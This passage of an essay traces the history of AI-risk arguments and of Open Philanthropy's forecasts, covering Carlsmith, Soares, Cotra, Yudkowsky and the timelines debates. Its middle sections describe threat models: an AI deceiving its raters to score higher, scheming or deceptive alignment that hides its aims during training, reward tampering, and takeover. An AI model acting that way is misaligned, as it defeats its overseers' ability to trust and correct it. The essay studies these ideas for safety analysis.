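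For the later premises, Carlsmith relied on Bostrom's list of abilities that a superintelligence could use to take over, and on a definition of existential catastrophe by FHI's Toby Ord. He also considered whether a more intelligent machine might come to want what is right. As a counterexample he gave a chess program whose goal is to lose, since nobody expects greater intelligence to make it start trying to win. The example is new, but the idea is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The pressure to deploy risky systems was also a familiar idea, since Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled a race in which competing teams neglect safety in a 2013 FHI report.

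Carlsmith thought the existing analysis most similar to his own was the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo's from 2020. Carlsmith thanked Yudkowsky and Soares in his acknowledgements, along with Christiano, Shulman and Karnofsky, so people at MIRI influenced the text directly as well as through their earlier writing.

### What formalizing changed

The explicit chain, the separate conditional probabilities and the $1 trillion threshold have no clear earlier source. Overall probabilities were not new, since Tallinn had given Karnofsky a double-digit figure in 2011, and in 2020 Ord had published an estimate of one in ten for the next century. The definition of APS systems combines older ideas in a new way, and Carlsmith noted that Yudkowsky had a closely related concept of strategic awareness. The definition is also less demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because an APS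 system needs to excel only at tasks that bring power.

Much of the argument had circulated in conversation before anyone set it out in numbered steps. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlined a similar case and said she had based it on "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading". That reading could have included Carlsmith, so her outline doesn't prove that the argument was widely shared before him. Later writers used his version as a reference. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has a table that matches its claims to his premises.

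Carlsmith reached a different conclusion from people at MIRI. They thought catastrophe was likely, while he initially put the probability at one in twenty. Bostrom had mainly asked what a superintelligence with the wrong goal would do. Carlsmith also asked whether anyone would deploy such a system, and whether people would stop the problem after a smaller disaster. He thought there was a good chance the answers would be reassuring. Yudkowsky later cited Carlsmith's report as evidence in his dispute with the funder.

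However, the chain doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) used a version from Carlsmith's appendix that condenses the six premises into three.

| Claim in the shorter version | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
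| Misaligned systems that people deploy cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares's total risk estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their differences on timelines account for a factor of only 1.3, and those on the difficulty of alignment for 2.7. The largest factor, almost 5, comes from their different expectations about what would happen after deployment.

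Soares thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very soon be able to kill everyone, so there would rarely be a warning. He also expected people to ignore any warning they got. Covid had cost about $10 trillion, and he predicted governments would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling", but he thought the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island was evidence that people do respond to warnings. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he expected research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would be dangerous enough to kill that many people and too weak to do worse.

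### Does multiplying many stages give too low an answer?

Soares also objected to the method. Yudkowsky had named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy after a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Yudkowsky recounts in *the multiple stage fallacy* that Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and, in August 2015, gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won. Six stages with an even chance each come to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

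Yudkowsky's main complaint was about conditional probabilities. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes him as saying that a forecaster considering a late stage must imagine a world in which every earlier stage has happened. A Trump who had won the early contests would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver was picturing in August, so the right probabilities for later stages can look overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of nomination at 75%. This meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by a 90% chance that the convention would choose him.

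Soares argued that Carlsmith's result showed the same bias. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, they get about 1.5% from a six-step argument and 12.5% from a three-step one. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares thought that an underlying cause such as a fast takeoff would probably make several premises true together. He got 69% when he assigned his own numbers to all six premises, compared with 77% for three, and suspected that the longer format had lowered even his own estimate.

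Carlsmith had anticipated the objection, and his report listed three ways the method could mislead. People may fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true, they may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. He had added the shorter version partly for these reasons. He had also restated the argument in terms of survival, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares pointed out that the restatement didn't help, because it made survival easy by requiring only that one premise fail.

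Soares illustrated the effect with an argument in which humanity's survival required at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a research culture that took alignment seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that the chance of survival was only 22.5%. Soares used these numbers, which were not his own estimates, to show that an outcome tends to look unlikely when it has to satisfy every condition.

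Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need several things to be true. For example, multiplying the probabilities is the right way to judge a prediction that somebody will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. He thought his case needed at least three claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He also doubted that routes outside his six premises made up more than half of the danger. Soares's version, he argued, needed a further premise that people couldn't survive without meeting all three of its conditions, because they might.

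He agreed that hidden causes could link the premises. One candidate was that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general", since anyone who came to trust Yudkowsky would raise several probabilities at once. He sketched but didn't adopt a two-step argument based only on whether advanced AI would arrive by 2070 and how likely MIRI's people were to be right about the danger. He took many of his premises from the earlier thinkers but did not treat their confidence as enough to settle the probabilities.

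Other writers have found weaknesses in both sides' arguments. In *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023), a sceptical forecaster noted that people see the low totals from chains of probabilities like Carlsmith's and conclude that the method is biased, when they could also conclude that the event needs several things to go wrong. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite bias. Someone who lists enough separate ways for a disaster to happen, and slightly overestimates each, can make it look nearly certain.

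Soares gave a good reason to distrust the 5%, but he didn't show that the right answer was close to 77%. Carlsmith's shorter version gave almost the same probability as the long one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the number of steps produced the result, because he was already used to the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. The disagreement about warnings matters more, since it would remain however many steps the argument had.

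The exchange may have affected Carlsmith's later estimate. He told Soares that he was thinking of raising the disempowerment premise, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it is more likely to be able to go further. Raising that premise alone from 40% to 80% would bring the total probability to 10.3%. He announced a figure above 10% the following year, but he did not attribute the change to Soares in the note.

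### Cotra's takeover argument

Cotra made a related case in July 2022, without a chain of probabilities. In her essay "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover", she imagined a company in a race that takes only obvious safety precautions. It trains one model on a wide variety of tasks and rewards it when people rate its work highly.

The model learns how its training works and what its raters like. Because raters make mistakes, a model that sometimes deceives them will score higher than one that is always honest, so training will push it towards doing whatever earns the best score. Cotra called this behavior "playing the training game". While people can check the model and retrain it, its best strategy is mostly to behave well. Once many copies are running companies and doing research faster than people can follow, the copies may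 do better by taking control, whether their goal is the reward itself or something else.

Karnofsky's 2016 example of a program that tampers with its own reward was a short version of this. Bostrom had already called such a sudden change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". Cotra added a concrete training method, explained why ordinary feedback would encourage deception, and stated the assumptions under which she expected a takeover. Her conclusion is more confident than Carlsmith's partly because she assumed the company would not take stronger precautions.

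### Scheming

Carlsmith returned to deception in a 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. He wrote it while working for the funder, according to Forethought's biographical page on him. The report's closest forerunner is "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including MIRI's Scott Garrabrant.

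Hubinger and his colleagues asked what happens when training produces a system that has goals of its own. Training selects systems that perform well, but it doesn't directly determine why they perform well. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people now use birth control. They also described a worse possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A system might understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and expect its makers to eventually stop modifying it. It would then have a reason to act as they wish until they stop.

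Carlsmith said in 2021 that this paper was the main inspiration for his discussion of the problem. He also used another of Hubinger's examples, a program that learns to leave a maze. If a green arrow marks every exit during training, the program may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and it will then fail in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

Carlsmith's 2021 report also contained an early version of an argument for expecting scheming. Many different goals would give a strategic system a reason to do well in training, whereas only a few would make it value good behaviour for its own sake. If training picks from all the systems that perform well, it may be more likely to pick one from the larger group. Carlsmith thanked Shulman for discussing this and quoted a similar point Christiano had made in 2018. The argument has a gap, because a large number of possible schemers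 doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce each of them.

The 2023 report gave much more space to this step, and to reasons why training might favour or discourage schemers. For example, a schemer has to spend some of its thinking on how to please its trainers, which could put it at a disadvantage against a system that just aims to do the task. Carlsmith also thought his 2021 report had given too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face before it tried to seize power, and he tried to correct this.

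He estimated a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer if developers used them to train goal-directed systems capable of scheming. In 2021 he had called such pretence "a fairly specific behavior" and said it wasn't clear how common it would be. The six premises had given a lower figure than MIRI's warnings, but after this closer study he saw scheming, a danger Hubinger and his colleagues had described, as a serious possibility.

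## Could critics still change the funder's views after 2016?

By 2021 Open Philanthropy had its own researchers and published reports, so a critic had to argue against positions the organisation had already defended in public. Soares's objections may have helped raise Carlsmith's estimate of the danger, but Carlsmith never said so. The evidence on timelines is better, because Cotra and Karnofsky both wrote down what had persuaded them and what hadn't.

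### Yudkowsky's attack on biological anchors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked Cotra's method of estimating the computing needed for transformative AI from facts about brains and evolution. The essay is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and a series of forecasters, ending with an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who by then worked for the funder, read a draft and suggested that Yudkowsky acknowledge his own prediction, made as a teenager in 1999, of a self-improving AI by 2020.

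The essay mainly argues that AI's arrival date depends on three things: how much computing people can afford, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. AI arrives when people can afford the computing they need, and that need falls as their knowledge grows, so forecasters can't find the date by graphing affordable computing alone.

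Yudkowsky thought biology couldn't supply the missing line, because engineers would use computing in a very different way from a brain. He argued that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People see the mistake there because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI use computation, so the same mistake looks like a reasonable estimate.

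Yudkowsky also pointed to earlier forecasts based on biology. In 1988 Moravec forecast that supercomputers would match the brain's 10^13 operations a second by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Around 2006 someone on the internet calculated that evolution had used about 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was far away. Each new forecaster thought the last one had measured the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the pattern by measuring a training run. Her median of about 2050 also fitted Platt's Law, a half-serious rule, credited to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away.

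Yudkowsky's most specific objection concerned algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky reckoned that this rate would have made AI researchers about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using only 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 system with about 50 times the computing. He found this absurd, because in 2006 nobody could train a neural network more than a few layers deep, and extra computing would not have solved that problem. He expected Open Philanthropy to say that its model fitted the past well, but he couldn't guess how it would argue this, so he left that line of the dialogue blank.

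Yudkowsky had trouble keeping his position consistent. He called Cotra's estimate worthless and also said it was predictably too late. His imaginary opponent objected that an estimate with no connection to the truth can't be wrong in a known direction. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He held that the method gave very little information about dates, and he believed on other grounds that Cotra's dates were too late. He gave no year of his own, though he admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

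### The replies

In the comments, Cotra answered the objection about algorithms. Her estimate for a given year assumed that a large team of good researchers would work on the task for two to five years with as much money as it needed. The team could invent new methods as well as buy computing. She thought such a team could have reached AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more computing, but she didn't know how much more. This reply removes the absurdity, but it makes her assumption very hard to test, because nobody can fund such a team in a past year.

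Shulman also defended the emphasis on computing. He thought a forecast should concentrate on what had changed most, and the computing used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Christiano had commissioned experiments with chess programs to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms. According to a comment under the essay, a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the winner's costs to far less than a thousandth. But the comment also pointed out that the old programs could hardly reach the 2015 standard on any hardware, and by that measure the new algorithms mattered more. The experiments therefore support Shulman on matching past performance, but Yudkowsky on reaching new levels.

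Karnofsky published *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) within weeks. He argued that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. If people could afford to build transformative AI by brute force in a certain year, somebody would probably have built it by then, by brute force or more cheaply. Cotra had made this argument in her report. She thought it made her dates somewhat too late, but also allowed for factors that could make them too early. Karnofsky had defended the method in the same way shortly before, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

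He thought Platt's Law proved little. His own median was about 2060, and some people who used the same report had medians 15 years away or less. He also admired Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. If it arrived by 2060, that forecast would look impressively close compared with the common belief that it was nowhere in sight, and closer still if it came as soon as Yudkowsky expected. Christiano added that Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec, who had expected ordinary personal computers to match the brain only by 2030.

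Karnofsky conceded that if someone expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, Cotra's report gave them no positive reason to change their mind. But he didn't abandon the method or say that his median had changed. He thought the real disagreement was whether a system similar to the language models of 2021 would work if it were made big enough. Yudkowsky suspected that such a system would stop improving soon after GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought it would probably work, given decades of further innovation.

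Years later, in an online discussion of the funder, Yudkowsky wrote that his critique was clearly correct in retrospect but had had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy. He said he had expected this, and so had put no more effort into persuading an organisation he considered "irredeemably broken". He blamed Cotra less than the people who commissioned and promoted the report. Another commenter objected that Cotra had shortened her timelines within two years, and took this as evidence that the organisation was not hopeless.

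People at the funder did pay attention to Yudkowsky's essay. An employee read the draft, the report's author answered a technical objection, and a co-founder wrote a long reply. "Zero impact" is still a fair description of the essay's effect on their conclusions, as far as they recorded it. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in the essay that reading Cotra's report had not changed his own estimate "in the slightest".

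The outcome has been mixed for both sides. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that Cotra's date was wrong mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress, which fits Yudkowsky's warning about the line that nobody could draw. But he also credits Cotra with foreseeing how well larger models would work, and finds that she was right on most points her contemporaries challenged. Language models did not stall near GPT-3, although developers also added training methods that GPT-3 did not use.

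### Cotra's revision in 2022

*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports that in August 2022, about eight months after the essay, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, though other accounts of her report give the earlier figure as 20%. Going from 15% to 35% triples the odds, from 15:85 to 35:65. This means that whatever she had learned or worked out since 2020 was, in her view, three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

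She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was an argument. In 2020 she had imagined that a transformative model would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If people alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, an AI that made AI research ten times faster would cut that to one year.

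Her second reason followed from this. In 2020 she had worried that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do, and that training for this would be very expensive because the model would have to practise long tasks. She had since seen little evidence that such learning was getting cheaper, but she now thought that an AI that only speeds up AI research might not need the ability. So she gave more weight to the possibility that training a transformative model would cost about as much as scaling up a language model to the size of a brain.

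She also stopped treating progress in chips and algorithms as a fixed trend. She expected faster progress than her report had assumed, because AI could speed up research, as in Davidson's takeoff model, and profitable AI products could attract more research money.

New evidence about AI came lower on the list. Deep learning had kept improving as models grew, but she had already given an 80% chance that this approach would work, so this raised her confidence only modestly. Models had also beaten forecasters' expectations on some tests. She was unsure how much weight to give that, and said she might have given it too little. She also corrected an error about prices, since a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had assumed.

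Cotra ranked arguments above the progress of AI models among the things that changed her view. The two are hard to separate, because it is easier to imagine an AI that automates AI research when programs that write code already exist. She also described social pressure. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late, while almost nobody told her they were too early. She realised that economists and most machine learning researchers would probably have said the opposite, but she was less curious about their objections than she thought she should be. But she had a reason to revise her dates too slowly as well, because a large change would make her earlier judgment look worse.

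Yudkowsky's essay may have added to this pressure, but Cotra doesn't credit him with any of her reasons. Her dates had moved towards his, but she still rejected the idea that AI would suddenly become far more capable when somebody stumbled on a "deep core of intelligence", which is close to what Yudkowsky and MIRI expected.

Public comments could still change a detail. Cotra's new forecast gave a 10% chance by about 2026, only 5% more over the next four years, and then another 20% over the six years after that. A reader pointed out that this dip made little sense and suggested replacing 2026 with 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 seemed a bit high and said she was tempted to make roughly that change.

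### The 2023 contest

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy opened its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered money for criticism, and it announced the results that September. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted new considerations that could affect its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how much catastrophic risk it would bring. An essay could qualify by changing a judge's central estimate or the spread of probabilities around it, or by clarifying a concept or a point of disagreement. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, whom Schukraft did not name in the announcement.

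Six of the 135 submissions won prizes totalling $225,000. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn". Soares had used this phrase for the danger that an AI's abilities would suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its alignment did not. The idea was MIRI's and was close to the "deep core" that Cotra had already rejected, so Pope's essay challenged her less than it challenged MIRI.

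David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won second prizes of $37,500 each. Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default below 1%, and Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe from the record of comparable events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won $25,000 each. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people would probably not threaten humanity's survival, and Bates examined how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk.

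Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The funder had not paid for the tournament, but it had decided to support these critics before it made the award. In December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

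Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays. They had sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and a different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that these caveats made the results hard to use, because nobody could tell which arguments had convinced the judges and which had only clarified a disagreement. Another was upset that the funder seemed to be growing less worried just as the danger became urgent.

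Schukraft answered that readers should not conclude that the winning essays had moved the judges "a ton". He said the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their beliefs, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. This only partly explains why the winners leaned that way. People who thought Open Philanthropy too relaxed about the risk, such as Yudkowsky, also disagreed with it, but none of the six prizes went to an essay warning that the risk was higher.

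Readers asked whether any submission had changed a particular judge's mind, which was one of the contest's tests of success. Neither the announcement nor Schukraft's answer describes such a case. In his report on scheming, published later that year, Carlsmith put the chance of a closely related danger far above Wheaton's 1%. The two figures rest on different assumptions, and Carlsmith may not have been a judge, but awarding Wheaton's essay a prize clearly did not commit the funder's analysts to its conclusion.

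### Why advisers had more effect

Cotra thanked Shulman for discussions behind three of her first four reasons, naming him with Christiano on automating AI research, with Kokotajlo on cheaper training, and with Davidson on the feedback from AI to research. Carlsmith had already thanked him in two reports. No other outsider appears so often in the funder's explanations of its views on AI.

Shulman helped persuade Cotra to expect AI sooner, but he was not passing on Yudkowsky's case. He had defended forecasts based on computing in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, and Cotra kept her method. Yudkowsky had, however, raised one of Shulman's points much earlier. In the essay, he recalls asking Kurzweil in about 2004 whether AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people would speed up the progress of computing itself. Cotra added a version of that feedback loop to her forecast 18 years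 later and credited Shulman with raising it. Shulman had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, but the idea goes back to Good, and there is no evidence that Shulman got it from Yudkowsky.

The form of the criticism probably mattered as much as who made it. Shulman proposed changes that Cotra could make within her model, such as an easier target or faster research. Yudkowsky told her to throw the model away. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had replaced the numbers he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people choose the numbers to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions. A model that can produce either 2030 or 2050 depending on its inputs is poor evidence for any date, but critics can use it to show exactly which assumption to change.

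The funder also formed its views partly on trust. Karnofsky called biological anchors the biggest "non-trust-based" influence on his timelines, which implies that he also relied on people whose judgment he trusted. But the funder's staff did not automatically adopt their advisers' forecasts. Cotra noted in her 2020 report that some of her technical advisers were confident the probabilities were too low, and she kept her figures until she had worked through the reasons herself.

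Outside ideas still reached the funder after 2016, mostly through a few people its analysts already consulted. Public criticism drew careful replies and small corrections, and the contest drew many essays but no recorded change of mind. Even the advisers had limited influence on grants in this case. Cotra wrote that earlier dates should in theory shift money towards AI risk from causes such as biological risk. In practice, the funder already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find and evaluate good grants for, and she expected the main effect to be more urgency in her recruiting.

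## Did the funder's views crowd out the earlier ones?

Yudkowsky thought that Open Philanthropy's conclusions were harmful as well as wrong. On 20 December 2025, a month after the funder became Coefficient Giving, he made this accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and invited people to refute it (Yudkowsky, 2025). He explained that people often asked him in private what he thought of effective altruism, and that he felt guilty about giving answers nobody had a chance to dispute.

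He claimed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly in Oxford, had reached their views on AI by bad reasoning, that those views controlled the funding, and that the groups promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His examples were Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose median was about 30 years away, and Carlsmith's estimate that the risk was about 5%. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with Cotra had mostly expected AI even later. He also remembered staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the funder's view, and that MIRI should address them if it wanted grants.

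Yudkowsky asked for counterexamples from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He wanted cases where someone who expected AI sooner, or thought disaster more likely than 10%, had controlled substantial funding, or where the funder had used its reputation to promote such views. He did not count private dissent or forum posts by mid-level staff. In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he explained that ChatGPT had changed which opinions earned people contemptuous looks. He suspected that the funder's opinions had always shifted to avoid such looks, which would make its later statements useless as evidence.

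Yudkowsky also gave the funder no credit for saying that AI might come early. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, while somebody else is shouting at everyone to get to the lifeboats, announces that in his expert opinion there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking within a week. In Yudkowsky's view, a mild warning from someone respectable makes people less likely to act on an urgent one. The comparison assumes that the ship is sinking. A commenter called titotal objected that nobody can yet call the funder's probabilities bad, because neither advanced AI nor the disaster has arrived.

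### What people at the funder believed

Yudkowsky had posted the same text on LessWrong as *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, and the replies, some from people who had worked for or with the funder, mostly confirmed his description of its views. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had been at a centre the funder supported, agreed that around 2020 the organisation's beliefs, if it had any, were a median timeline of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin. He thought this left out a lot of detail, and he didn't remember the funder trying to promote those beliefs.

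Karnofsky, who oversaw the funder's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, restated his November 2021 forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the leadership expected AI later than Cotra did. But Karnofsky had also written that he could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40% or 50%, and would struggle to understand anyone who put it below 10%. By the time of the exchange, he thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

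Yudkowsky's case is weaker on the size of the risk. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether an AI takeover would happen, meaning anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% is below that lower bound. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, said he had thought Carlsmith's estimate silly at the time, and that most people making AI risk grants at the funder had expected worse. When another commenter quoted Karnofsky, Yudkowsky replied that it was still an unhelpful thing to say on a sinking ship. Even so, the funder's co-founder had said publicly that the risk could be far above 10%.

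The claim about Oxford also had problems. In 2017 Toby Ord asked eight staff at FHI, not including Bostrom, to draw curves showing when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, without seeing one another's curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as a typical Oxford effective altruist, said that his 2017 views on timelines had been wrong, but that people shouldn't treat them as representative of others there. He also recalled that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report.

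Ord's record is good evidence because the participants drew their curves long before the dispute. It shows what people at FHI believed, but not that they made those beliefs public, since Ord gave the figures in his reply eight years later.

### Whether those beliefs controlled the money

A funder can act on a possibility it considers unlikely. Suppose its staff think there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, and that a grant made now would do ten times as much good in that case as it would if AI arrived late. The grant would do more good in the early case because nobody would have time to do the work later. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected benefit and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. About 70% of the expected benefit comes from the early case, which the staff think is less likely.

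Shlegeris said that the funder had reasoned in roughly this way. He thought most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than the reports' headline figures, because staff thought they could help more in those scenarios. He argued that the staff would have made very different grants if they had planned only for AI more than 30 years away with a risk below 10%. Shah agreed that the beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research.

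Karnofsky added that he had spent a lot of time asking what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He compared this to a trader who can decide whether to buy a stock without forecasting its exact price. He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted less policy work and as much spending as possible from the funder. Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, but his 2016 statement that a 10% chance within 20 years was needed to give AI such high priority supports his account.

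Yudkowsky thought a funder's attitude mattered as well as what it funded. If a funder told researchers that AI was probably far off and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but that it would pay for some papers just in case, he expected the papers to do more harm than good. He thought some researchers would adjust their opinions to please the funder, and the funder would choose others because they already agreed with it. He did not estimate how much each effect contributes.

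Shah's experience suggests otherwise. He once asked someone from Open Philanthropy what the funder believed about a question, and the person refused to answer because the funder didn't want grantees to adjust their work to its beliefs. Shah found this frustrating. Yudkowsky, however, remembered staff telling him which beliefs MIRI needed to address. Both memories may be accurate, since employees may have behaved differently, and Shah's research centre already had funding while MIRI was asking for it. Shah didn't rule out that some researchers had conformed anyway.

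Money may have mattered more for public advocacy than for research. Shah said he didn't know whether the funder had been unwilling to pay for work telling the public about shorter timelines or greater danger, but he didn't recall many such projects being ready for funding in 2020. Muehlhauser has since acknowledged that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said other donors would pay for such work and there were too few good proposals. His remarks are about more recent grants, so they don't show what happened before 2022.

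The reply that most supported Yudkowsky came from a commenter who remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom the funder worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. If the commenter's memory is right, some of the people who expected AI soonest stayed quiet on purpose, and readers later saw only the longer dates in Cotra's report. But this is one anonymous person's memory of a confidential event, and the speakers were worried about a race rather than about looking foolish.

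The funder's own research also included a case for earlier dates. Davidson's takeoff model, which let AI speed up its own development, moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT came out, so a cynic could suspect that the funder had waited until the conclusion was respectable. Someone who helped build the model replied that a working version had existed since December 2021 and that Davidson's report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. This is a good answer to the cynic, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test, because the funder had not yet publicly put its name to the report.

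Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had also worked at FHI, saw the reports as honest attempts to work out what was true and to let others criticise the reasoning. He thought the reports' connection to a large funder made them harder to judge, but that this mattered less than the progress they made. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but thought they had failed at the harder task of forming beliefs without being influenced by the reactions of their funders and friends, and hadn't realised how hard it was.

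### A former MIRI director at the funder

Muehlhauser's history complicates the charge, since he ran MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, where he later led grantmaking on AI governance and policy. In a personal post, he wrote that his "inside view", the conclusion he reaches from his own reasoning about AI, had been since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". His all-things-considered view also allows for the record of comparable predictions and the opinions of other people who have thought about the subject. It is more agnostic, and he has not consistently concluded from it that catastrophe is more likely than not.

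Yudkowsky has suggested that effective altruists speak mildly about the danger largely because of what is acceptable to say in polite company. Muehlhauser thinks the two men differ mainly in how confident they believe anyone can be about poorly understood technologies arriving in poorly understood circumstances. He also thinks people who agree with Yudkowsky should make their case loudly and often, though he expects most concrete progress to come from people working behind the scenes.

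Muehlhauser's post shows that at least one senior grantmaker found MIRI's argument persuasive, but not that he made grants because of it. Yudkowsky would probably object that by lowering his estimate out of deference to others, Muehlhauser let them overrule him. If the people he defers to learned the subject at organisations his employer funded, their agreement also gives him less independent evidence than it seems to. He doesn't say who they are, so nobody can check. Agreement among rationalists has the same problem because they defer to Yudkowsky, and Shah thought that both communities underestimated how much they deferred.

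### How the forecasts have aged

Yudkowsky's complaint is more serious if the beliefs the funder displaced were more accurate than the funder's. One LessWrong commenter doubted that they were. The commenter guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy without people would have been about 2056, a few years after her date for transformative AI. Yudkowsky had never published a formal forecast, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which the commenter took to imply a median of 2028.

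The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky would have done better if such an AI arrived before 2037, and Cotra if it arrived later. He thought there was a 55% chance that it would arrive by 2037, so he judged Yudkowsky to be only mildly ahead. Using 2037 favors Cotra, because the midpoint between 2029 and 2056 is about 2042, which would give Yudkowsky a larger lead.

| When | Who | Middle estimate | What would have arrived |
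|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Yudkowsky, in a half-joking bet | 2030 | AI that kills everyone |
| 2017 | Eight FHI staff | 2034 | AGI |
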